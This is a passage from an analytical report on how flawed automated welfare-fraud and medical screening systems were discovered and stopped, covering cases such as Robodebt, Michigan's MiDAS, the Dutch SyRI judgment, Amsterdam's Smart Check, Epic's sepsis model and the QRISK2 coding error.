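Tribunal rulings did not stop the scheme either. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt, and he made several similar rulings that year. The department did not appeal. It accepted the result in each case but kept averaging other people's income. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other claimants had no easy way to learn that they could win. In 2018 the department's secretary raised concerns with its chief lawyer about whether the scheme was lawful, but the scheme continued.

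The government found it harder to ignore the prospect of a court ruling that would apply to everyone. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in early 2019, the department recalculated it to zero, which removed the need for a judgment. Deanna Amato then brought a second case. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. BTW Media describes how it consented to orders in Amato's case the same month, after accepting that averaged tax data could not lawfully establish her debt.

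Publicity probably helped bring this about, since legal aid lawyers knew there was a large problem to litigate and claimants knew whom to call. But it took a lawsuit to correct the scheme. The Australian Government acknowledged in its response to the royal commission that other checks should have stopped the scheme long before the court did.

Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully demanded A$1.73 billion from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In 2020 the government cancelled all debts based on income averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised that June, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Claimants first settled a class action for A$112 million. After the royal commission uncovered new evidence, they won a second settlement of A$475 million for about 125,000 people, which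 a judge approved on 23 June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

Parliament passed a bill in September 2026 to protect the new payments from certain deductions (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). Victims should receive their money by the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it will not refer them for prosecution because their key admissions cannot be used in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including Morrison.

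Robodebt would have failed even with better code, because the tax office's annual figures lacked the information the department needed. Automation increased the number of reviews. Staff had already reviewed about 20,000 files with discrepancies for each of the earlier years, according to a passage of the royal commission's report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces. By late 2016 the automated scheme was starting about that many reviews every week. Making recipients disprove the debt was a policy decision. But Australian law forbade the harsh result, unlike Dutch law, which the courts then read as requiring it, so Australian officials could have prevented the harm by following the advice they already had.

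### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made the same averaging mistake. On 1 October 2013 it switched on MiDAS, a $47 million system that could find suspected fraud, decide the case and collect the money. If an employer reported only a total for the quarter, MiDAS spread the earnings evenly over 13 weeks, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. Someone who earned $3,900 in the first six weeks, then lost her job and drew unemployment benefits for the next seven, would appear to have earned $300 in each of those seven weeks.

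MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, sometimes only to an online account the person had stopped using years earlier. It asked why they believed they were entitled to benefits and offered a list of answers, including "I needed the money". The system's rules treated anyone who chose that answer as guilty of fraud, even if they had also denied giving false information on purpose. The rules treated anyone who failed to reply within 10 to 14 days the same way.

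State law allowed a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. MiDAS billed one woman $7,095 for the supposed overpayment and $28,380 as a penalty. If people didn't pay, the agency took their tax refunds and part of their wages. Gilman reports that people lost their homes and attempted suicide. Her counts of the resulting bankruptcies range from more than a thousand to over 11,000.

The often-repeated figure that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time comes from the agency's own review of 22,427 cases, reported in December 2016 (FOX 17, 2016). That was fewer than half of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The agency finished a fuller review in August 2017, and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports lower error rates.

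| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review: decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review: referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Full review: both groups together | 62,784 | About 70% |

The full review left out 4,955 cases that had already been appealed. In most of the reversed cases, people had still received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency. In an earlier, partial count, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency found no overpayment in 5% of reversals and owed a refund in 13% (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

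MiDAS was wrong mainly about intent, which it had no way to determine. A finding of intent could raise a $1,000 repayment to $5,000.

The difference between the 85% and 44% error rates may not be due to human review, because investigators may have received the stronger cases, and the court noted that staff could decide cases by the same rigid rules as the computer. The court also cites an agency estimate that only about 14.8% of fraud findings were potentially automatic, while the 2017 review counted 40,195 of 62,784 (64%) as resolved by computer. The two figures probably use different definitions, since a staff member might open a case that the computer then decided.

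The agency adopted this design although its consultants had recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed, according to the court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*. An agency lawyer testified that he had advised against the automatic fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. Legal aid offices received a great many calls soon after the launch, and by 2014, Gilman writes, judges hearing appeals had issued more than enough rulings to alert the agency.

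Claimants sued state officials in April 2015, and the agency turned off the automatic decisions in August, after 22 months. Accounts of the reason differ. The agency's director testified that staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. Gilman credits federal pressure, the lawsuit, intense media attention and public outcry. Both accounts may be right, but much of the pressure came later. In September 2015 the director was still arguing to the US Department of Labor that automatic decisions were lawful. The department published its critical report in November, and the 93% figure appeared 16 months after the switch-off. MiDAS is weaker evidence that scandal changes practice than its reputation suggests, because the lawsuit and the staff's warnings could have been enough to end the automatic decisions.

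Switching the system off also did not help people who already had fraud findings against them. The agency kept taking money from one plaintiff until July 2016 and agreed to suspend collections only in a February 2017 settlement. The legislature later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

The agency's finances help explain why it was slow to act. An owner deciding whether to stop a system weighs what it would lose by abandoning the system against the harm the system does to it. In Michigan, the system benefited the agency for a while because false findings brought in money. The fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public, and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. Gilman reports that the agency had also dismissed nearly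 all of its fraud investigation unit when it adopted MiDAS, so returning to human decisions meant finding people to make them.

The software did more of the harm here than in the Netherlands because it accused people of fraud rather than only selecting them for a check. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of people in two years, which a harsh clerk making the same error could not have done. Examiners later reviewed the findings that rested only on a missing reply and overturned every one. But the agency wrote the decision rules, and the legislature set the penalties. Malik, Viljanen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context* that automation made configuration mistakes a permanent feature of the system and produced more disputes than the appeals process could handle.

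The people affected received small amounts in compensation. Michigan refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, according to the Michigan Governor's Office's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). In January 2024, a court gave final approval to a class action settlement worth another $20 million, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). More than 3,000 people would share it, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* by the claimants' lawyers, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers.

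Holding individuals responsible proved harder. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled in favour of two agency supervisors because the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the supervisors breached clearly established law. Gilman reports that two contractors settled the same case for a total of $180,000.

After the scandal, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency still collected money before checking whether claimants owed it. In 2022 another group of claimants sued because the agency had made them repay benefits before their appeals were over. The case ended in a $55 million settlement affecting more than 23,000 workers, according to the agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit* (2025).

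### The UK's child benefit suspensions

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), corrected a faulty check within weeks. In August 2025 the government announced that HMRC would use travel records to find people who had moved abroad but still drew child benefit, and forecast savings of £350 million over five years. HMRC then suspended payments to about 23,500 families whose records seemed to show that they had left and not returned. Thousands of them were still living in the UK. Some families in Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, and their return was not recorded because the Irish land border has no passport checks. Others had booked a flight but never taken it.

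The Guardian and The Detail, a Belfast news site, reported the errors in late October 2025. Parliament's Treasury Committee demanded an explanation, and by mid-November HMRC had apologised, started reviewing the suspended cases and changed its procedure. It began comparing the travel records with payroll tax records, which show whether someone still has a job in the UK, and giving families a month to reply before stopping any payments.

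Incomplete travel data produced the false flags, but families lost money only because HMRC chose to suspend payments before asking questions. For most families, the harm was much smaller than in the other cases. Child benefit was worth £26.05 a week for an eldest child, so two months without it cost about £210. That could hurt a poor household, but the case is closer to a publicised fault than to a public tragedy.

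HMRC probably responded quickly in large part because it had little to give up. It had used the payroll check in its pilot and dropped it for the full rollout, so it could fix the problem largely by restoring the check, and the programme and its forecast savings could continue. Australian ministers could not repair Robodebt this way. They had no cheap way to calculate the debts without averaging, and admitting that averaging was unlawful meant repaying the money they had already collected. The British families could also prove their case with a letter from a school or an employer, while a Robodebt recipient might need payslips from five years earlier.

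## Welfare fraud systems stopped by an auditor, a court or a pilot

Rotterdam, Amsterdam and the Dutch state each gave up a welfare fraud system that had not caused a public tragedy. Rotterdam acted after its audit office criticised the model, Amsterdam after a failed pilot, and the state after losing in court. But court rulings and official criticism can take years to change practice. South Africa's government is still appealing against a judgment from January 2025, and a Swedish agency kept its model for about seven years after an official inspectorate criticised it.

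### Rotterdam's audit office

In 2017 Rotterdam began scoring its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model from the consultancy Accenture. The city ranked them by score and called in about 1,000 a year from the top of the list, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' opinions of the recipient.

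The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree used a series of yes-or-no questions about a person to produce a number, and the model combined the 500 numbers into a score. It learned which answers to treat as suspicious from 12,707 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). Those investigations were a poor sample of people on welfare, because some had started with anonymous tips or with checks on a whole category of people. Only 52 of the people in the data were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have had about 880.

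The city's internal auditors found that the model's developers had thought carefully about preventing bias, according to the government's answers in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (2021). The city's independent audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, was much more critical in April 2021. Its report, *gekleurde technologie*, warned that inputs such as low literacy could stand in for ethnicity and bias the results, and that recipients had no good way to learn what part the algorithm had played in their selection. The city accepted all six of the office's recommendations.

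WIRED and Lighthouse Reports, which later investigated the model together, wrote that the Dutch government had commissioned the critical review. But the findings they describe match those of the city's audit office, which almost certainly carried out the review.

Sources also disagree about when the city stopped using the model. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI* says the city switched it off immediately, while the journalists date the suspension to late 2021. The later date looks more likely, because when members of parliament asked the government to halt the model, the responsible state secretary replied in June 2021 that this was up to the city and did not mention that it had stopped. The city therefore probably took six to nine months to suspend the model after the audit report. The city's own tests had shown that some groups were over-represented among the high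 scores, and if those tests came before the audit report, the delay was longer.

National newspapers covered the audit report, although there was no known victim. Within days, the trade union federation FNV (2021) urged the city council to stop profiling people.

The journalists published their reconstruction in March 2023. They had obtained the code under freedom of information laws, and the city handed over the model when it faced possible court action. They used it to score more than 12,700 real people from the training data. Those who had not met the Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely to be placed in the high-risk tenth as those who had, and parents were slightly more than twice as likely as people without children. By some measures in the city's evaluation, the model did little better than random selection. The journalists could not determine whether the groups it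 flagged most often had also broken the rules more often, because the city refused to release those results.

Rotterdam last used the system in 2021, so the 2023 investigation cannot have forced the city to suspend it, although Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) says it did. Publicity may have helped end the replacement, which the city was still developing when the investigation came out and had paused by the end of June 2023.

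In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), the city argued that under its old practice a high score led only to a routine conversation about whether the benefit was still correct, and that staff handled these conversations the same way for people picked at random. If so, most false flags did far less damage than in Michigan or the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. But Lighthouse Reports describes a mother of two whom the city investigated repeatedly although she had done nothing wrong. She said the investigations had harmed her health.

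Stopping one model did not fix the city's oversight. In a second review in 2024, the audit office identified more than 60 potentially risky algorithms, while the city's public register listed eight as high-risk.

The municipality of Nissewaard stopped its fraud algorithm in 2021 after the research institute TNO tested it. According to Tweede Kamer (2021), TNO found that the program could give different results for the same input, and that it was hard to check whether the supplier met the legal requirements. A caseworker looking at a single score could not have noticed that the results were inconsistent.

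### The SyRI judgment

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, let Dutch public bodies pool their records on people's work, taxes and benefits and search them for signs of fraud. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, they used it only in neighbourhoods with many low-income households. The Dutch privacy regulator and the Council of State, acting as adviser on legislation, criticised the plans in 2014, before the rules took effect, but the government went ahead.

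A coalition of civil rights groups sued in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life. The court accepted that the state may link data and use algorithms to fight fraud. It objected that nobody outside the government could see which facts raised a person's risk, how the model worked or how officials had validated it. People also had no clear way to check whether the system had used their data correctly. The judges held the state's refusal to disclose the risk model against it, which matters for other cases because claimants who must first prove that a secret model is biased will usually lose.

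The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The case took just under two years, but the judgment came more than five years after the warnings of 2014. The state also had little to lose by ending SyRI. De Volkskrant had reported in June 2019 that the system had not uncovered any new fraud, and Rotterdam's mayor had ended a local SyRI project before the judgment.

The correction was also narrow. OpenGlobalRights calls the court victory hollow because the government was already preparing a law, nicknamed "Super-SyRI", that would let public bodies and private companies share even more data. The Dutch Senate passed the law in June 2024. The judgment stopped one system and forced the government to explain later ones better, but politicians still wanted to find fraud by linking data.

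### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with almost no income. Since April 2022 people have had to apply online, and the social security agency compares their applications with government databases and bank records. If the two disagreed, the agency had to follow the bank records under the 2022 rules.

That check has trouble telling income from other money. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) gives the examples of a temporary loan and money received on someone else's behalf. If an unemployed man's sister sends him R700 to buy food for their mother, the system could record him as having too much income for the R370 grant, because the limit is R624 a month.

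Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, according to Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The government cut the income limit from R595 to R350 at the same time, so automated checks did not cause the whole drop. The civil society group Black Sash challenged the new rules in June 2022, and the case ended in a settlement.

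The appeals process could not reveal the errors either. Rejected applicants could not submit new evidence, so the agency largely repeated the original check. The claimants in the later court case put the database error rate at 33% and the share of appeals rejected at 99%, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). An official who saw only the rejection rate might conclude that the checks were accurate. In court, the government's lawyers conceded that the appeals process was too narrow.

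About 8 million people receive the grant. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants sued in July 2023. On 23 January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found the online-only applications and the bank and database checks unlawful. It also ordered the government to raise the grant and the income limit over time. The government got permission to appeal in March 2025, and an appeal normally suspends such an order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November, according to Damons's *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026).

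The cost of complying helps explain why the government is still fighting the case. The National Treasury told the judges that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to Damons's *South Africa* (2026). Most of that would presumably come from paying more money to more people. Letting applicants apply in person, or show that a deposit was a loan, should cost much less. The claimants had good reason to bring everything in one case, but these cheaper changes are now delayed until there is a decision on expanding the grant.

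### Amsterdam's live pilot

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Its developers knew about the earlier Dutch failures and tried hard to avoid repeating them. They chose a model whose workings people can follow and limited it to 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, leaving out gender, nationality and age. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

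In the autumn of 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent people on welfare. The council persuaded officials to drop some of the variables, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council had only advisory power, and the city continued the work.

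In the first bias test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

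The developers then reweighted the training data. Suppose 100 non-Western applicants in the data had serious errors in their paperwork. If each counts as 0.7 of a case, the model trains as though there were only 70, so it associates that group's characteristics with errors less strongly. Giving more weight to Western applicants with errors also narrows the gap between the groups. After this change, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

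Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that balancing two large groups could hide unfairness to smaller groups within them, such as migrant women. He also thought it wrong in principle to judge applicants by what other people had done.

The live pilot, planned to start in March 2023, scored nearly 1,600 real applications while caseworkers reviewed the same files. Smart Check was built to flag fewer people than the caseworkers, but it flagged more and was no better at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. One likely reason is that the developers had trained it on people whom investigators already suspected, whereas the pilot covered ordinary applicants. Tests on old investigations would not have revealed that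 difference.

The project's manager wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it hard to defend a biased algorithm and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. Fear of blame, which usually gives officials a reason to hide a fault, gave him a reason to stop because the system was still a pilot and he could present the decision as prudent.

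The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year, but no budget yet depended on those savings. The city decided to stop about eight months after the pilot's planned start and 20 months after the Participation Council's letter.

When the city stopped Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions its own tests had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to the old method was also a choice. The city promised a report on bias among caseworkers but has postponed it several times. The pilot was valuable because it protected applicants from a bad replacement, but it did not reduce the bias they already faced.

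### Sweden's ignored inspectorate

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming benefits for staying home with a sick child. In 2018 the Social Insurance Inspectorate, the state body that reviews the agency's work, concluded that the selection method did not ensure equal treatment. The agency disputed the analysis and kept the system. In 2020, according to Amnesty International, a former data protection officer at the agency warned that the profiling broke European data protection law, but the agency continued to use it.

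In November 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an investigation of the system. The agency had refused to give them details of how the system worked, so they analysed data that the inspectorate had collected for its 2018 review. They found that the system disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a university degree. Sweden's privacy regulator opened an inspection in June 2025. On 18 November 2025 the regulator announced that the agency had stopped using the system, and it closed the case.

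The delay was about seven years from the inspectorate's warning, but less than a year from the press exposure. The evidence had barely changed, since the journalists worked from the inspectorate's data. But now the public knew, and a regulator with the power to ban the system had started asking questions. No individual victim came to represent the story, so publicity was enough here without a tragedy.

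### What the quick corrections shared

The owners that stopped using a fraud model soonest had let someone examine it closely, could switch it off themselves, and did not depend on it much.

| System | Who could examine it | Who could end it | What the owner stood to lose | First warning to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | The city's audit office | The city | A ranking little better than chance | Probably 6 to 9 months |
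| Smart Check | The city's own analysts | The city | Savings that existed only in forecasts | 20 months |
| SyRI | Nobody outside the state | The state or a court | A system that had found little or no fraud | More than 5 years |
| Sweden | The inspectorate | The agency or the privacy regulator | A selection method it had defended | About 7 years |
| South Africa | Courts and claimants, in part | The government or a court | Up to R139 billion a year if it loses the whole case | No stop after more than 4 years |

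Sweden's inspectorate had access to the model but no power to end its use. Amsterdam's Participation Council had the same problem, although it turned out to be largely right. Rotterdam's audit office could not order a stop either, but the city followed its advice, perhaps because it could easily do without the model. Rotterdam was still selecting people at random and by category, so it could drop the score without suspending its checks. Low dependence on the system seems to matter most, as it did with Britain's child benefit checks. Five cases are too few to settle this, particularly since the systems that were easiest to abandon were also among the least useful.

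There are two good arguments for the view that practice changes only after a tragedy. First, courts are slow. SyRI kept running after its first warnings for about as long as Robodebt did after the legal advice against it, and the South African claimants are still waiting. Second, several of the systems that were stopped quietly were stopped after a scandal over a different system. Rotterdam's audit office published its findings three months after the Dutch cabinet fell over childcare benefits, and Amsterdam's officials said they had learned from past failures. SyRI is harder to explain this way, because the claimants went to court six months before newspapers began covering the childcare benefits affair, although the judges ruled after it had become a national scandal.

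### The British live test

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model that selects claims for review in Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The department promises that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). That should prevent a repeat of Michigan, where software issued the fraud findings itself, but it does not prevent biased selection, because staff who see only the claims the model picks cannot tell which other claims it should have picked instead.

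In October 2026 a member of parliament asked the department how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those suspicions proved correct, and how the results differed between groups protected by equality law. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records that the department gave none of these figures and replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the live test if a review does not count as a fraud investigation. Rotterdam drew the same distinction, but it may matter less to claimants if they have to hand over their bank statements either way.

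In February 2024 the department's analysts checked an older model for bias and found that it selected people at different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. The model checks requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, and the department judged it reasonable to keep using it. The public learned of the analysis only that December, when The Guardian reported on documents that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained through a freedom of information request.

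## Medical screening tools: corrections by researchers, regulators and headlines

Faults in medical tools tend to become public more easily than faults in welfare systems, since hospitals record what happened to each patient and many employ researchers who publish what they find. But publishing the faults does not guarantee that anyone will fix them. A British regulator had a faulty heart-risk calculator switched off within weeks of hearing about it, while US clinics went on using a mammography aid for at least nine years after a large study suggested it did more harm than good.

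### A score that predicted spending instead of illness

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, and many use commercial software to choose the patients. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and health policy researcher, and three colleagues tested one such product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, which the journal Science published in October 2019. Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, identifies the developer as Optum, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth.

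The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, without using race, and hospitals treated the predicted cost as a measure of how ill the patient was. In an invented example, two patients have equally severe diabetes and kidney disease. The white patient sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year. The Black patient lives further from the clinic, struggles to get time off work and costs $10,200. If the hospital offers extra help to everyone with a predicted cost above $11,000, only the white patient gets it. The prediction for the Black patient was accurate, because she did cost less. She would have to become sicker or see more doctors before the programme accepted her.

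The gap in this example is realistic. Care for Black patients in the study cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally ill white patients. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. In a summary on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, Obermeyer (2020) estimates that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

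An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem, because it would have compared predicted costs with actual costs, which matched well for both groups. Obermeyer's team found it because they also had the patients' diagnoses and test results, so they could check whether people with the same score were equally ill.

Morse reports that Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many other kinds of data when they select patients. Those data may reduce the effect in some hospitals, but they do not explain why equally sick patients got different scores. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the finding came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. When Obermeyer's team contacted the company, however, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same bias,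 which largely answers this concern. The team and the company then built a version that predicted a mixture of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 84%.

Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the researchers were still working with the developer when the study came out. New York's financial and health regulators also sent a letter about the algorithm, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 124*. Although this is the best-known study of bias in a medical algorithm, seven years after the study there is still no public count of the hospitals that adopted the repaired version, so it is unclear whether or when the fix reached patients.

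### Epic's sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs look like those of many other illnesses. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records to a large share of US hospitals, offered them a sepsis model that repeatedly scores each patient from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. The US Food and Drug Administration had not reviewed the model before hospitals adopted it.

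*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, February 2019) was an early check of the model, using 2017 data from five Colorado hospitals. One of the co-authors was an Epic employee. The model beat the hospitals' existing warning score, but it typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after staff had first drawn blood for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Part of the delay may have been because the model did not run in emergency departments. Even so, the finding was a documented sign that the alerts often came too late to help.

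The model became notorious after Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in June 2021. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations, and only about 12% of those patients had sepsis.

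Researchers usually summarise such a model with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The Michigan team found 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

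Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the difference to how Epic had built the model. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to pick out patients whom doctors were already treating. It even used antibiotic orders as an input.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) used data from 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations to recalculate the model's accuracy after removing predictions that came too late to be useful.

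| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looks excellent by one count but does slightly worse than guessing by another. Some of the drop is unavoidable because less is known about a patient early on, but doctors need the help before they order the tests.

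According to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied to the 2021 study by saying that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold, and that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The complaint about the threshold is weak because Epic recommended a threshold between five and eight, and Kamran and colleagues write that a hospital committee at Michigan had chosen six for its actual alerts. A higher threshold would also have missed more patients.

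The point about the 183 patients is better, because they had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly, so an alert could have helped them. The model flagged 38 patients for every one of these. That might be worthwhile if each alert took a minute to check and doctors still read the thirty-eighth carefully. In practice, the software sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*.

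The health news site STAT also investigated the model, and in October 2022 it obtained documents showing that Epic was overhauling the tool. According to STAT (2022), Epic had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Epic released the new version that November, 17 months after the Michigan study and 45 months after the Colorado one. No patient's story drove the coverage, so publicity seems to have been enough to get Epic to change the model without a tragedy.

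Hospitals moved much more slowly. In May 2025 Epic reported that 125 health care organisations were using the old version and 78 the new one, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. That August more than 100 were still using the old one. Switching takes work because a hospital has to match its records to the model's inputs and train the model on thousands of past cases. Still, for almost three years after the vendor had a replacement ready, many hospitals kept using a model that researchers had publicly discredited.

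The updated sepsis model is clearly better than the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had switched to the new version. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. At a threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours.

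Even these figures may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because they include patients who are easy to score low, such as someone who visits the emergency department with a sprained ankle. Dutta and colleagues tested the new version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024 and found an AUROC of 0.89 overall, but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. They ran this test silently, with the model scoring real patients but showing the scores to no one, before the hospitals decided whether to use it. If the first buyers had tested the old version this way, they could have found its faults without relying on it.

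Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools and found an AUROC of 0.65 for sepsis, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic fairly objected that most of those studies covered its first-generation models. No study has yet shown whether the new version saves lives, and Wong, Currey and colleagues did not set out to measure that.

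### The QRISK2 calculator

About 2,600 British general practices kept their records on SystmOne, made by the company TPP. The software included QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Since 2014, national guidance has recommended offering statins to people with a risk above 10%, down from 20%, if changes to diet and exercise don't help enough.

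QRISK2 read diagnoses in one coding system and SystmOne stored them in another, so TPP had to translate between the two. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP left out some codes and translated others wrongly. Suppose a man has an irregular heartbeat that raises his risk from 8% to 12%. If the calculator did not recognise the code for it, his doctor would see 8% and have no reason to offer him a statin. Errors in the other direction could put healthy people on a drug they did not need.

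The calculator's formula was fine. Geddes explained in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to GPs, that it gave correct answers on its own website, and also in SystmOne if a doctor cleared the form and typed in the patient's details. A doctor who compared either answer with the one from the pre-filled form might have noticed the difference, but the form was pre-filled to save doctors from typing in the details.

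| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | The earliest errors begin |
| Early 2016 or before | Pop-up messages warn GPs that scores may be inaccurate |
| April 2016 | TPP identifies the coding errors and reports them to the NHS's information centre |
| 26 April 2016 | The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, hears of the problem |
| 29 April 2016 | GPs receive lists of patients whose scores may be wrong |
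| 11 May 2016 | The MHRA writes to GP practices |
| Mid-May 2016 | TPP disables the calculator on the MHRA's instructions |
| 9 June 2016 | The MHRA announces that the fault is fixed |

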